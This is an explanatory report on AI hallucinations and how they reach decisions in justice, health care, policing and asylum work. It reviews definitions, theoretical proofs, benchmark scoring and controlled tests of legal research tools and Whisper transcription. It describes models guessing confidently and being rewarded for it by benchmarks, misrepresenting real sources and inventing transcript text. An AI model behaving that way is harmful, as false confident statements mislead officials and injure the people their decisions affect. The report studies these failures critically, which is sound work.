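# AI hallucinations in justice, health care and security, and their harm to fundamental rights

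## What a hallucination is and how it can reach a public decision

An AI hallucination is a statement that a system presents as fact although it is false or not supported by the source the system was given. The systems discussed here are language models, which are trained on large amounts of text and produce new text by predicting what comes next. Courts, police forces, immigration offices and clinics now use them to transcribe speech, summarise files, search documents, draft texts and give advice. A hallucination can therefore end up in a judgment, a medical record or a letter refusing someone asylum.

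The best-known hallucination in court filings is a citation to a case that does not exist. Matthew Lee, who tracks such filings for the legal magazine *Counsel*, describes an Australian decision of August 2025, *JML Rose v Jorgensen (No 3)*, in which the judge blacked out the false citations so that AI systems would not spread them further. In health care, AI scribes record medical consultations and draft the clinical notes. In *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026), the Office of the Auditor General of Ontario describes a test in which a provincial agency gave vendors of this software simulated recordings to write up. Some of the notes contained the finding "no masses found", although nobody in the recordings had discussed masses. In Heber City, Utah, a program that drafts police reports from body-camera audio wrote in a summary that an officer had turned into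 a frog. The Disney film *The Princess and the Frog* had been playing in the background (Axios, *How AI turned a Utah police officer into a frog*, 2026).

The error about the frog did little damage because no reader would believe it. "No masses found" is more worrying because it is what a doctor expects to see in a normal note.

### False about the world, or unfaithful to a source

The word "hallucination" has had more than one technical meaning. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, trace it to work on machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the original text. Researchers on summarisation then applied it to any passage that the source document did not support, even if the passage was true. As models improved, the word also came to cover answers that were factually wrong.

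An answer can be a hallucination under one of these meanings but not another. Suppose a model receives a passage giving Sherlock Holmes's address as 221B Baker Street, and a user asks where Holmes lives. The model answers that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. A researcher on summarisation might score this as a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while a researcher on general question answering might score it as correct.

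Liu and colleagues deal with this by making the standard of truth part of the definition. An evaluator first chooses a reference world, which may be a document, a database or the real world as good authorities describe it. The evaluator then sets a rule for conflicts, such as "the document overrides general knowledge", and splits the output into claims, each of which is true, false or unknown. In symbols, an output *y* is a hallucination if and only if some claim *c* in *y* has *T*(*x*, *c*) = false, where *x* is the input and *T* is the function that assigns the truth values. In one of their examples, a news article reports that a company earned $2.1 billion in a quarter and missed analysts' forecasts. A summary that gives the right revenue but states that the company beat the forecasts contains a false claim and so counts as a hallucination. The reference world can also be a model's training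 data, as in the new tests in *HalluLens* (2025), which treat the factual accuracy of the model's answers as a separate matter.

Public offices need different standards for different documents. A summary of a witness's evidence should match the evidence, including any untrue parts, because a judge deciding whether the witness lied needs to know what the witness said. An answer to a question about the law should match the law in force. A legal citation has to pass both tests: the case must exist, and it must contain the point the lawyer cites it for.

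The scheme is too lenient for official records in one respect, because Liu and colleagues do not automatically treat a claim of unknown truth as a hallucination. For example, "no masses found" in a patient's note reports the result of an examination. If nothing in the consultation supports that statement, the note is defective even if a later scan shows no masses. The older rule from summarisation, which counts any statement without support in the source as a hallucination, works better for such records.

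### Neighbouring kinds of error

Some hallucinations, usually called fabrications, invent something, such as a court case or a symptom. Others, called misrepresentations, attach false content to a real source, for example by citing a genuine judgment for a rule that the judges never laid down. Misrepresentations are harder to catch, because a lawyer who looks up the citation finds a real case and has to read it to discover the error. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Li, Yi and Chen (2025) similarly distinguish between fabricating a source and misattributing content to one.

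An omission is a relevant fact that a summary or note leaves out. Omissions need to be counted separately from false statements because a reader could check every sentence against the source and find them all correct.

An ordinary transcription error is a mishearing, where a sound in the recording is written down as the wrong word, such as "fifty" for "fifteen". Speech-recognition software can also hallucinate in the full sense, producing words that match nothing in the recording. *New sources of inaccuracy?* (Shao, 2025) cites fabricated content in medical transcripts from OpenAI's Whisper system. In the Utah case, the transcription may have been accurate. The film's dialogue was on the recording, and the mistake was to treat it as part of what happened to the officer.

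Hallucination figures depend on which errors an evaluator counts as hallucinations. Ontario's auditor reported on notes from 20 approved scribe products. Nine of the products hallucinated, 12 recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed, and 17 missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of two tests. The auditor's figure of nine covers only fabrications, but under Liu and colleagues' definition a wrong drug is also a hallucination because it contradicts the recording. The figures also depend on what counts as a single error. For *One note in three* (2026), an audit of three AI scribes in use, a panel verified 618 findings in 565 notes. Merging the findings that a single correction would fix left about 265 distinct errors, while merging those with similar descriptions left between 352 and 529. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language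 models for medical education and healthcare*, a review of the medical literature, did not pool numbers from its 21 sources, partly because they defined hallucination differently.

In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) argue that only a confident error should be called a hallucination, because an answer that admits uncertainty, such as "I don't know", warns the reader. They examined papers on text with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences and found that only 35% defined it this way. Of 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 agreed that researchers should separate hallucination from uncertainty, but only four said their own work had done so. When Kim and colleagues re-tested 14 published methods, those meant for detection flagged admissions of uncertainty more often than confident errors. A public body that buys a "hallucination detector"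 may therefore get a tool that mostly flags answers its staff would have doubted anyway.

A wrong face match is a different kind of error from a hallucination. Face recognition software calculates how similar two images are, and a false match occurs when photographs of two different people score above a threshold. The result is a real photograph of a real person, but the wrong person. An operator can raise the threshold to reduce false matches, although the software will then miss more true ones, and an officer can compare the two photographs side by side. A hallucinated sentence doesn't come with a source passage to compare it to, so someone has to find the right passage or establish that none exists.

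### The dispute over the word

In psychiatry, a hallucination is a sensory experience without an external stimulus. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, object that a language model has no sensory experiences. They propose "confabulation" instead, the clinical term for producing false details without recognising them as false, but concede that fewer people know the word.

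The term "confabulation" has acquired two technical meanings that contradict each other. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* defines it as a claim that is wrong and arbitrary. For example, when asked repeatedly for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model gives the right protein on some runs and a wrong one on others. Kim and colleagues use the term for an error that survives every rephrasing of the question, which suggests that the model lacks the fact or cannot reach it. They call an error that comes and goes a "semantic illusion". The distinction is useful because rewording the question can fix unstable errors, while stable ones probably need outside information or retraining. However, the shared label can mislead anyone comparing studies.

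Some philosophers prefer the term "bullshit" to "hallucination", using Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech that is indifferent to truth. They think "hallucination" misleads policymakers by suggesting that a system tries to represent the world and sometimes misperceives it, and that linking it to a reliable database should therefore fix the problem. Fisher (2024), in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, accepts that models can bullshit, meaning they can answer factual questions without first assessing whether the answer is true. But Fisher argues that models can avoid this with appropriate guardrails, and that the tendency depends on how a particular model is built.

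Judges disagree about the word too, and for them the issue is responsibility. In *JML Rose* the Australian judge rejected "hallucination" as "a term which seeks to legitimise the use of AI" and preferred plain words such as "fabricated" and "fake". In *Noland v Land* three judges of the California Court of Appeal found it "a particularly apt word", because the attorney takes the invented material as real and repeats it to a court. In England and Wales, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) adopts the term and makes judges personally responsible for whatever appears in their name. A clear rule about who must answer for the text seems more important than the choice of word. The metaphor does little harm where such a rule exists, and a better metaphor would not make up for the lack of one.

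### Five jobs in public bodies

The tasks these systems do differ mainly in what a checker can compare the output with. A checker can compare a transcript with the recording, and a summary with the original text. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary lists summarising long documents as a potentially useful task, provided that the judge takes care over accuracy and still reads the underlying documents.

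In **search**, the system looks through a collection for relevant material. Many products use retrieval, in which software finds passages and gives them to the model to answer from. The startup Longeye is testing systems that search jail phone calls, interviews and police footage. Its chief executive told Axios that investigators should use the chatbot to find the moment that matters, then take that moment to court, not the chatbot. This is sound advice about hallucination because the recording replaces the model's description of it, but it does not help when the search misses a relevant call.

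**Drafting** produces the text of a report, a letter or a decision. Police departments from San Francisco to Georgia are piloting tools that turn body-camera audio into written narratives. In a British tax case, *VP Evans v HMRC* (2025), the judge disclosed that he had used AI to produce a case-management decision. He thought the case suitable because both sides had made their arguments in writing and nobody's honesty was in question. A draft usually mixes facts from the file with connecting sentences added by the model, so a checker has to separate the two before checking anything.

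Advice is the hardest use of AI to check because the answer may come with no source. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary does not recommend AI tools for legal analysis, or for legal research that a judge cannot verify independently. It also recognises that a chatbot may be the only advice some people without a lawyer get, and that they rarely have the skills to verify it.

### How one false sentence becomes a refusal

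Suppose a man applies for asylum. He writes in his statement that soldiers raided the family house in March while his brother was at home and he was at work. He gives the same account at his interview, through an interpreter, and the forty-page transcript is accurate. The caseworker asks a language model for a two-page summary, which includes the sentence "The applicant was at home when soldiers raided the house in March."

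The house, the soldiers and the month all come from the man's own account, and somebody was at home, but the model has merged two brothers into one person. The caseworker compares the summary with the written statement, wrongly concludes that the man has contradicted himself, and asks the system to draft reasons. The draft reads: "The applicant has given inconsistent accounts of where he was during the central event of his claim. This damages his credibility." The caseworker agrees, because the conclusion is fair given the documents open on the screen.

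The letter then reads: "We do not accept that you have given a credible account of the events that caused you to leave. We do not accept that you are at risk on return." It contains an inference from the false sentence, but not the sentence itself. A supervisor who checks will find that the letter follows from the reasons and that the reasons follow from the summary.

However much a reviewer knew about the country or the raid, they could find the mistake only by checking the transcript. Human review is the rule that a person must check a system's output before anyone uses it. It protects this man only if the reviewer reads the passage about March in the transcript, which is the work the office wanted the summary to save. Caseworkers also misread long transcripts without software, and because this case is invented, it cannot show which happens more often.

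### Why errors matter more in this setting

Someone who gets a bad answer from a shop's chatbot can usually go to another shop, but a public body can force people to comply with its decisions. Police officers can arrest people, immigration officers can detain and remove them, and courts can take away their homes and children.

The person affected by a decision often cannot see the file behind it. The man in the example gets the letter, which contains nothing he could recognise as a mistake about his interview. He can protest that he was consistent, but unless he or his lawyer obtains both the transcript and the summary, he cannot show where the supposed inconsistency came from. Shao suggests that such errors may also go unchallenged because hallucinated content often has no identifiable author or agenda for a sceptical reader to question.

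Errors can also spread when records are reused. MDLinx, in *‘Please, please proofread your AI notes’*, lists disability insurance reviews, employment accommodations and legal proceedings among the later uses of a medical note, and adds that a discrepancy over when symptoms began can raise doubts about a person's eligibility for benefits. In law, Lee warns that when judges reprint invented cases in full to expose them, lawyers, litigants and AI systems may pick the cases up again from an official source. A correction made in one place may never reach the copies, and some harm can no longer be corrected by the time anyone finds the error. For example, an appeal court that quashes a removal decision cannot undo what has already happened to the person since they were removed from the country.

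A fundamental right is one that a constitution or human rights treaty guarantees, such as the right to liberty, a fair trial or private life. A public body interferes with a right when it limits that right through something it does or fails to do, and it must justify the interference in law. When an official acts on a hallucination, the interference is usually the resulting arrest, search or removal rather than the hallucination itself, but storing false information about someone in an official file can also interfere with their private life.

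Whether a state can justify limiting a right depends on the right. Under the European Convention on Human Rights, the ban on torture and inhuman treatment is absolute, so no public interest can justify a breach. Nor may a state send anyone to a country where they face a real risk of such treatment. The right to respect for private life is qualified, so a state may limit it through a measure that the law allows, that serves a legitimate aim and that goes no further than necessary. Some rights fit neither description neatly. For example, the Convention protects liberty but lists the grounds on which a state may detain someone.

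A false sentence can defeat the protection of both qualified and absolute rights. If the summary of a phone call contains a threat that nobody made, a search of someone's home can look necessary. An absolute right cannot be weighed against other interests, but an official still has to decide what the facts are. In the asylum case, everyone accepts that the state may not return the man to torture, but the office relies on an answer he never gave to conclude that he faces no such risk.

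## Why language models hallucinate

Developers usually build a language model in two stages. During pretraining, they adjust the model to predict the next word in a huge collection of text as accurately as possible. During post-training, they train the resulting "base model" further so that it follows instructions and makes fewer false statements. Theorists understand fairly well why base models hallucinate, but they are less certain why the problem survives post-training.

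A language model can predict text well and still write false statements. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) gives the example of a sentence reporting that a named woman had a tuna sandwich at a named restaurant last Tuesday. A phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" or "salad" after "tuna" predicts well, because both words often come next. But if the same model writes whole sentences about who ate what and where, nearly all of them will be false, because only a tiny share of the meals it could describe were ever eaten. The invented finding "no masses found" in the Ontario tests may have a similar origin. The phrase is common in notes of physical examinations, so it is a likely continuation whether or not the doctor examined the patient.

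Kalai and Vempala argue that writing one word at a time does not statistically explain hallucinations, because any set of probabilities for whole documents can be rewritten as equivalent probabilities for each next word. This challenges a popular explanation, in which a model writes an opening such as "Adam Kalai was born on" and then has no true way to finish. They accept that limits on computing power could still make the word-by-word method matter in practice.

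### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and Vempala prove a minimum rate at which calibrated base models must hallucinate. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she gives a 30% chance of rain. Similarly, the pieces of information that a calibrated language model generates with a given probability appear in real text with that probability on average.

The proof concerns arbitrary facts, such as a person's birthday or what they ate for lunch, which nobody can work out from a rule or from other facts. Any training set will lack some of these facts. A method that goes back to Alan Turing uses the share of observations that appear exactly once to estimate what share of the facts in new text will be missing from the training set. Suppose a training set contains 1,000 mentions of birthdays, and 200 of them are the only mention of that person's birthday.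 Then about 20% of the birthdays in new text from the same source will be missing from the training set.

A calibrated model has to leave about that much probability for facts it has not met. It has no means of telling which of the unfamiliar candidates are true, so it spreads the probability across all the plausible ones, and almost all of those are false. For at least 99% of training sets, this gives:

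hallucination rate ≥ share of facts appearing once − miscalibration − 300 × (facts ÷ possible falsehoods) − 7/√*n*

Here *n* is the number of training documents. The last two terms are tiny when the training set is large and falsehoods vastly outnumber facts. If half of all statements about people's lunches appeared only once in the training data, a calibrated model would get about half of its statements about them wrong.

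Most of the assumptions favour the model: the training data contain no errors, each document contains at most one fact, and nobody gives the model a misleading prompt. The result also requires that no fact missing from the training data be much more likely than the others. This restriction matters because a model could learn that someone eats the same lunch every day and then correctly guess a lunch missing from the data.

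The theorem does not explain the best-known hallucinations, which are references to publications that do not exist. Authors and publishers advertise published work, and indexes list it, so most references should appear many times in the training data. Kalai and Vempala therefore see no statistical reason why a model must invent references. The same reasoning probably applies to leading court judgments, which later judgments and textbooks cite repeatedly. The theorem is more relevant to obscure tribunal decisions, which may appear only once in the training data.

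### From judging statements to generating them

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general argument that covers prompts, answers of "I don't know" and other kinds of error. It compares writing a true statement with the apparently easier task of recognising one.

Imagine a test in which half the statements are valid ones from the training distribution and half are errors picked at random from all plausible errors. Any language model can take this test. It labels a statement valid if it gives that statement a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of plausible errors, and otherwise labels it an error. Kalai and colleagues prove that

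generation error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ

where |*V*| is the number of valid statements and δ measures miscalibration at that threshold. For a question about a birthday there are 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", so |*V*|/|*E*| is about 0.5%. If the model misclassifies 10% of the statements and δ is 1%, at least 18% of what it generates will be wrong.

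The proof covers the two mistakes a classifier can make. When the classifier accepts an error, the model must generate that error with a probability above 1/|*E*|, which is more than twice the error's weight in the test. When the classifier rejects valid statements, the model gives them too little probability. If the model is calibrated, the missing probability has to go to other statements below the threshold, nearly all of which are errors.

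Pretraining tends to keep δ small. If δ were not close to zero, simply scaling some of the model's probabilities up or down would improve its predictions, and training makes improvements of that kind.

The argument links hallucination to well-understood reasons why classifiers fail. Models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns. For birthdays, which follow no pattern, Kalai and colleagues derive the same minimum hallucination rate as the earlier proof. They also show that a calibrated model can come close to this minimum, so it could not be much higher.

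Other errors arise because the model is badly suited to the task. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered "2" or "3" in ten trials. The model processes text in chunks of several letters, which makes individual letters harder to count. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one D. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) suggests that invented references are also errors of this type, because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database, even if the titles appeared often in its training data.

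Training text can also be wrong or out of date. A model that accurately reproduces a repealed immigration rule from that text still gives a false answer about the law in force.

### Marking that rewards guessing

Post-training could teach a model to answer "I don't know" when a guess would be unreliable, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the industry's benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, discourage this. Most give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it, so a model that always guesses will outscore an equally knowledgeable model that admits uncertainty. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, gave partial credit, though possibly less than for a fair answer containing hallucinations.

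They propose charging for mistakes. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points, where *t* is a confidence threshold. If an answer has probability *p* of being right, its expected score is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*)

This is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot how long she has to appeal against an eviction order, and the model's best answer has a 60% chance of being right. With *t* = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points, so the guess has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, and the better response is to send her to an adviser. The same guess has an expected score of +0.6 under plain right-or-wrong marking.

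Results from two OpenAI models show how much the marking matters. Kalai and colleagues tested both on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The table shows their results per 100 questions and their scores under three penalties.

| | Right | Wrong | No answer | Score, no penalty | Score, penalty 1 | Score, penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6 | 76.8 | 2.6 | 20.6 | −56.2 | −209.8 |
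| GPT-5-mini | 16.0 | 20.8 | 63.2 | 16.0 | −4.8 | −46.4 |

On accuracy alone, o4-mini scores higher than GPT-5-mini, although it gave more than three times as many false answers. GPT-5-mini scores far higher under either penalty, but a system that answered nothing would have outscored both.

Kalai and colleagues then tried a simple remedy on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered a question twice, compared its answers, and gave no final answer if they disagreed. This reduced false answers but also lowered accuracy for all four models. Gemini's accuracy fell from 71% to 61%. A developer who judged the remedy by accuracy would reject it. When the researchers stated the scoring rule in each question, the remedy improved every model's score at every penalty for wrong answers they tried. When there was no penalty, they used the comparison to choose the better answer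 instead of withholding one. This check will still miss the stable errors that Kim, Gal and colleagues describe, because a model that gives the same wrong answer twice passes it.

Stating the penalty in the question did not eliminate overconfidence. Without the remedy, all four models still scored below zero when a wrong answer lost 3 or 9 points. Telling GPT-5-mini to make its best guess had a stronger effect in the other direction, cutting its share of unanswered questions from 63.2% to 1.5% and raising its false answers from 20.8% to 76.7%. A public body that instructs its chatbot always to give a best answer could likewise get false answers to many questions the chatbot would otherwise have left unanswered.

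The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but it is less certain that benchmark scoring is the main reason hallucinations persist. Kalai and colleagues show that popular tests reward guessing and that a useful remedy scores poorly on them, but they do not examine how any developer, including OpenAI, where most of them worked, chose its training methods. They also concede that real users rarely state how confident an answer must be, so a test that states it is less realistic in that respect.

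### What retrieval fixes and what it leaves

Retrieval deals directly with rare and outdated facts. If the software finds the current statute and puts it in the prompt, it matters much less how often that statute appeared in the training data. Kalai and Vempala point out that looking facts up in a database can help even when the database contains nothing beyond the training data.

The search can still return the wrong passage, such as a repealed version of a rule or a judgment about a similar but different question. The model may then summarise that passage accurately, and a reviewer who compares the two will find nothing wrong. The search may also return conflicting passages, which the survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) lists among the reasons why systems that answer from outside documents remain prone to hallucination. If the search finds nothing useful,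 right-or-wrong marking in training still rewards guessing, as Kalai and colleagues note.

The model may also misread the right passage. Judges often set out a losing party's argument before rejecting it, and a model could report that argument as the court's ruling, with a genuine citation. In the asylum example, better search would not have helped, because the model already had the whole transcript when it merged two brothers into one.

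Kalai and Vempala find no clear statistical reason why a model must contradict a document it has been given, because a system could check each statement against the document and discard the ones that fail. They add that when OpenAI released GPT-4, it reported a larger reduction in these errors than in errors of general knowledge. But the checker also has to read the document accurately, and another language model may make the same mistake.

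An office can reduce the risk by asking for an extractive summary, which copies selected sentences from the source, instead of an abstractive one, which paraphrases them. Alansari and Luqman report that paraphrasing is more prone to hallucination. Extracts from the asylum interview would have kept the man's own words about where he was, although a badly chosen extract can still leave out a sentence that explains another. Alansari and Luqman conclude that no single method removes hallucination, and they favour combining several. Controlled tests can measure how often legal and medical products fail despite such measures.

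### Why speech systems write words during silence

Some speech-recognition systems, including OpenAI's Whisper, also generate text piece by piece. They choose each word using the sound and the words they have already transcribed. When someone speaks clearly, the sound rules out almost every wrong word. During silence or background noise, it rules out very little, so the choice depends mostly on which words usually come next in a transcript.

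A transcription system should produce no text for silence. It learns this only if its training data include enough silent stretches paired with blank transcripts. It can learn to write text during silence from online video captions, which sometimes show credits or a message to viewers while nobody is speaking. Once the system has written a few invented words, those words make similar ones more likely to follow.

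This explanation is based on how the systems work, since the theorems do not deal with silence specifically. A partial remedy would therefore be to run a separate speech detector first and transcribe only the parts where it detects a voice. This should work well in a silent room, but less well in a noisy ward or with a faint speaker. Errors during silence matter in hearings and consultations because distressed witnesses and patients with speech difficulties pause more than most people.

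### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Kalai and Vempala say explicitly that readers of *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* should not conclude, despite its title, that nothing can be done. Much of the disagreement arises because "inevitable" can mean either possible in principle or certain to happen in practice. Language models commonly give every possible string of words at least a tiny probability, so each of them could in principle produce a falsehood, but if that probability is small enough, nobody may ever see one.

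*Innovation* (2026) explains that Kalai and Vempala's framework has no separate notion of truth and defines a fact as any statement that the source of the training documents could contain. In this sense, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that is absent from Wikipedia, even if the statement is a correct new inference. This definition is a reasonable simplification for a proof, but it does not test whether a statement is true.

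Kalai and colleagues give a simple counterexample to the claim that hallucination is inevitable. A program that looked up answers in a database, used a calculator for sums, and replied "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate. The theorem does not apply because the program is not calibrated in the required sense, which here means only that its output does not resemble its training text. People who write about someone's birthday rarely stop to admit that they have forgotten the date, so a model that imitates their writing faithfully rarely does either. OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before post-training and less so afterwards. A less calibrated model can be better for someone who needs reliable answers.

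OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* accepts that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions have no available answer, but says hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain. Abstaining can make a model less useful, however, and a program that answers "I don't know" to every question is useless even though it is never wrong. Kalai and colleagues also cite theoretical work showing that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid output or fail to produce the full range of valid output.

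OpenAI has an interest in that conclusion, but the mathematics supports it. The theorems set a minimum error rate for calibrated base models on arbitrary facts, not for finished products. How much a product can reduce its errors and still be useful depends on how well it separates reliable answers from unreliable ones, which has to be measured.

### How often current models answer falsely

*AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark from the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, asks difficult factual questions in fields including law and health. Its net score subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, which also include partial answers and refusals. A rate of 50% therefore does not mean that half of all answers are false.

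Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest net score, 67, with 79% of its answers correct. This implies that about 12% were wrong and 9% were partial or missing. Its hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among those that were not correct, is therefore roughly 57%.

A low hallucination rate shows that a model seldom guesses, but the model may still know little. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon have the lowest rate, 4%, so each answered at most about 4% of all the questions wrongly. They achieve this by answering fewer questions. Neither has one of the three highest net scores, and the published figures imply that each answered at most about 66% of the questions correctly. The next lowest rate, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a far smaller model.

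Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 51%, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, without a loss of accuracy. Those figures come from an earlier set of questions, so they can't be compared directly with the ones above. They are also only a rough guide to GPT-6.2 Astra, the model that followed.

Progress over the past year has been large but uneven. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that even the best models gave right answers only slightly more often than wrong ones. The top net score has since risen to 67, although the company removed questions that had become too easy. Some of the gains came from greater knowledge rather than less guessing. Artificial Analysis (2026) attributed Claude Fable 5's lead in June to its accuracy, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reported that Claude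 Opus 5 scored higher overall than its predecessor, but its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50%.

The best model therefore depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Imagine a model that answers 60 questions in 100 correctly and 2 wrongly, and leaves 38 unanswered. If the penalty for a wrong answer is one point, Fable 5.2 scores 67 and the imaginary model scores 58. If the penalty is three points, Fable's score falls to 43 and the imaginary model's to 54. An office that decides asylum claims has good reason to set the penalty higher still. It would also need a different test for its summaries, because AA-Omniscience measures what a model can recall, not whether it reports a transcript correctly.

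## What controlled tests of legal and medical tools found

In a controlled test, researchers give a system questions or recordings for which they know the right answer, then check its output. Lawyers and doctors mostly buy products that connect a language model to a legal database or a microphone, so benchmarks of general knowledge such as AA-Omniscience are a poor guide to how these products perform. Careful independent tests of the products are scarce, and the most detailed ones used software from 2023 and 2024.

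### Legal research tools that cite real cases

LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, dominate the American market for legal research. Between October 2023 and January 2024 they launched three chatbots that use retrieval. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and a Thomson Reuters executive said that retrieval reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero".

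In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) checked these promises with 202 questions. They registered the questions publicly before running them, to show that they had not kept only the ones the tools got wrong. Eighty were general research questions, some from bar exam papers. Another 70 concerned law that differs between courts or had recently changed, 30 asked for simple facts such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise.

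The researchers counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or was correct but cited a source that did not support it. They called an answer incomplete if the tool refused to answer or gave a correct answer without citing any authority. The last column below leaves out the incomplete answers and can be calculated from the other figures.

| | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, among complete answers |
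|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | about 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | about 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | about 45% |

Ask Practical Law AI searched only a collection of practice guides written by the company's lawyers, and it left most questions without a complete answer. Nearly half of the complete answers it did give were wrong or wrongly sourced. Counting all the questions makes it look as safe as Lexis+ AI, because the incomplete answers lower its error rate.

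All three products hallucinated less often than GPT-4 did without retrieval, which suggests that retrieval helps. The comparison probably overstates their advantage, because the researchers instructed GPT-4 not to hedge "unless absolutely necessary", which encourages a model to guess. Even so, direct answers from Westlaw's tool and Ask Practical Law AI were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's.

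In most of the errors that Magesh and colleagues describe in detail, the tool misrepresented a real source rather than inventing a case. Westlaw's tool reported that a federal appeals court had recognised a statute as unconstitutional, when the court had in fact rejected the defendant's argument that it was. Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law against camping on state land as if it were in force, and cited the judgment that had struck it down. When asked for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, it offered a real case that a different judge had decided. LexisNexis could still defend its slogan as literally true, because the links did lead to real documents.

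The tools displayed the documents they had retrieved, so the researchers could often work out what had probably gone wrong. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations but only 20% of Westlaw's. Reasoning errors contributed to 61% of Westlaw's, often when the model misread relevant documents the software had found. Better search would therefore prevent a larger share of hallucinations in Lexis+ AI than in Westlaw's tool. Westlaw's tool also sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. The researchers suspect that the software wrote the text first and then withheld citations to cases flagged as bad law. If so, a feature meant to protect lawyers was hiding the source of statements they needed to check.

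Westlaw's tool also wrote the longest answers, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI. A longer answer contains more statements, so it is more likely to include a false one. But length cannot explain the whole difference, because Westlaw's answers were about 60% longer and its hallucination rate was roughly double.

These figures are approximate. A fourth marker re-marked 48 of the answers and agreed with the original marks 85% of the time. With 202 questions, sampling error alone is about five percentage points either way on the 17% figure and six or seven on the 33% figure. More importantly, the researchers deliberately chose difficult questions and do not present their results as the error rate for everyday legal queries. But rates also stayed high on general research questions, so hallucination was not confined to the hardest material.

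The figures also do not describe the products on sale now. The researchers noticed the answers changing during the tests, and LexisNexis released a second version of its tool soon after they finished with the first. The study is good evidence that the marketing claims of 2024 were false, but a court buying a research tool in late 2026 cannot use it to predict that tool's error rate. Repeating the test is harder than it should be, because LexisNexis's terms of service forbid automated queries, and Thomson Reuters refused three requests for access to Westlaw's tool, then agreed once the first results were out. A court system or a ministry could avoid this problem by writing a right to test into its contract.

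### Speech recognition and people who pause

Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Careless Whisper*, tested OpenAI's Whisper in the spring of 2023 on 13,140 short clips from a research archive of interviews. Of these, 5,335 came from people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and the rest came from a control group. In its transcripts of 187 clips (1.4%), Whisper added phrases or whole sentences that nobody had spoken.

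To find these additions, the researchers ran the clips through Whisper twice, at most a few weeks apart. They looked for passages that differed between the two runs and made the transcript longer than the one a human had typed, then checked them by hand. This method misses any additions that appeared word for word in both runs, so the true rate was probably higher than 1.4%.

Some of the invented text was harmless repetition, but 38% of the hallucinated transcripts contained something the researchers considered harmful, such as violence, made-up relationships or illnesses, or links to websites. One speaker, describing a picture, said only that a boy was going to take an umbrella. Whisper added that "he killed a number of people". In the transcript of a police interview, an invented sentence like this could be taken for a confession.

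Whisper hallucinated on 1.7% of the clips from speakers with aphasia and 1.2% of those from the control group. The gap widened slightly, to 1.8% against 1.1%, when the researchers compared speakers of similar age, education and background. Clips from speakers with aphasia had no detectable speech for an average of 41% of their length, against 15% for the control group. This fits the explanation that a system hallucinates more when the audio contains less speech. But pauses probably don't explain the whole gap, because among speakers with aphasia, the clips that produced hallucinations had only a little more silence than the others, 42.4% against 40.6%.

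When Koenecke and colleagues reran the 187 problem clips in December 2023, Whisper hallucinated on only 12, nine of them from speakers with aphasia. In the spring, it had hallucinated in 312 of 374 attempts at the same clips, so chance alone does not explain the drop. The researchers credit an update that OpenAI made in late November.

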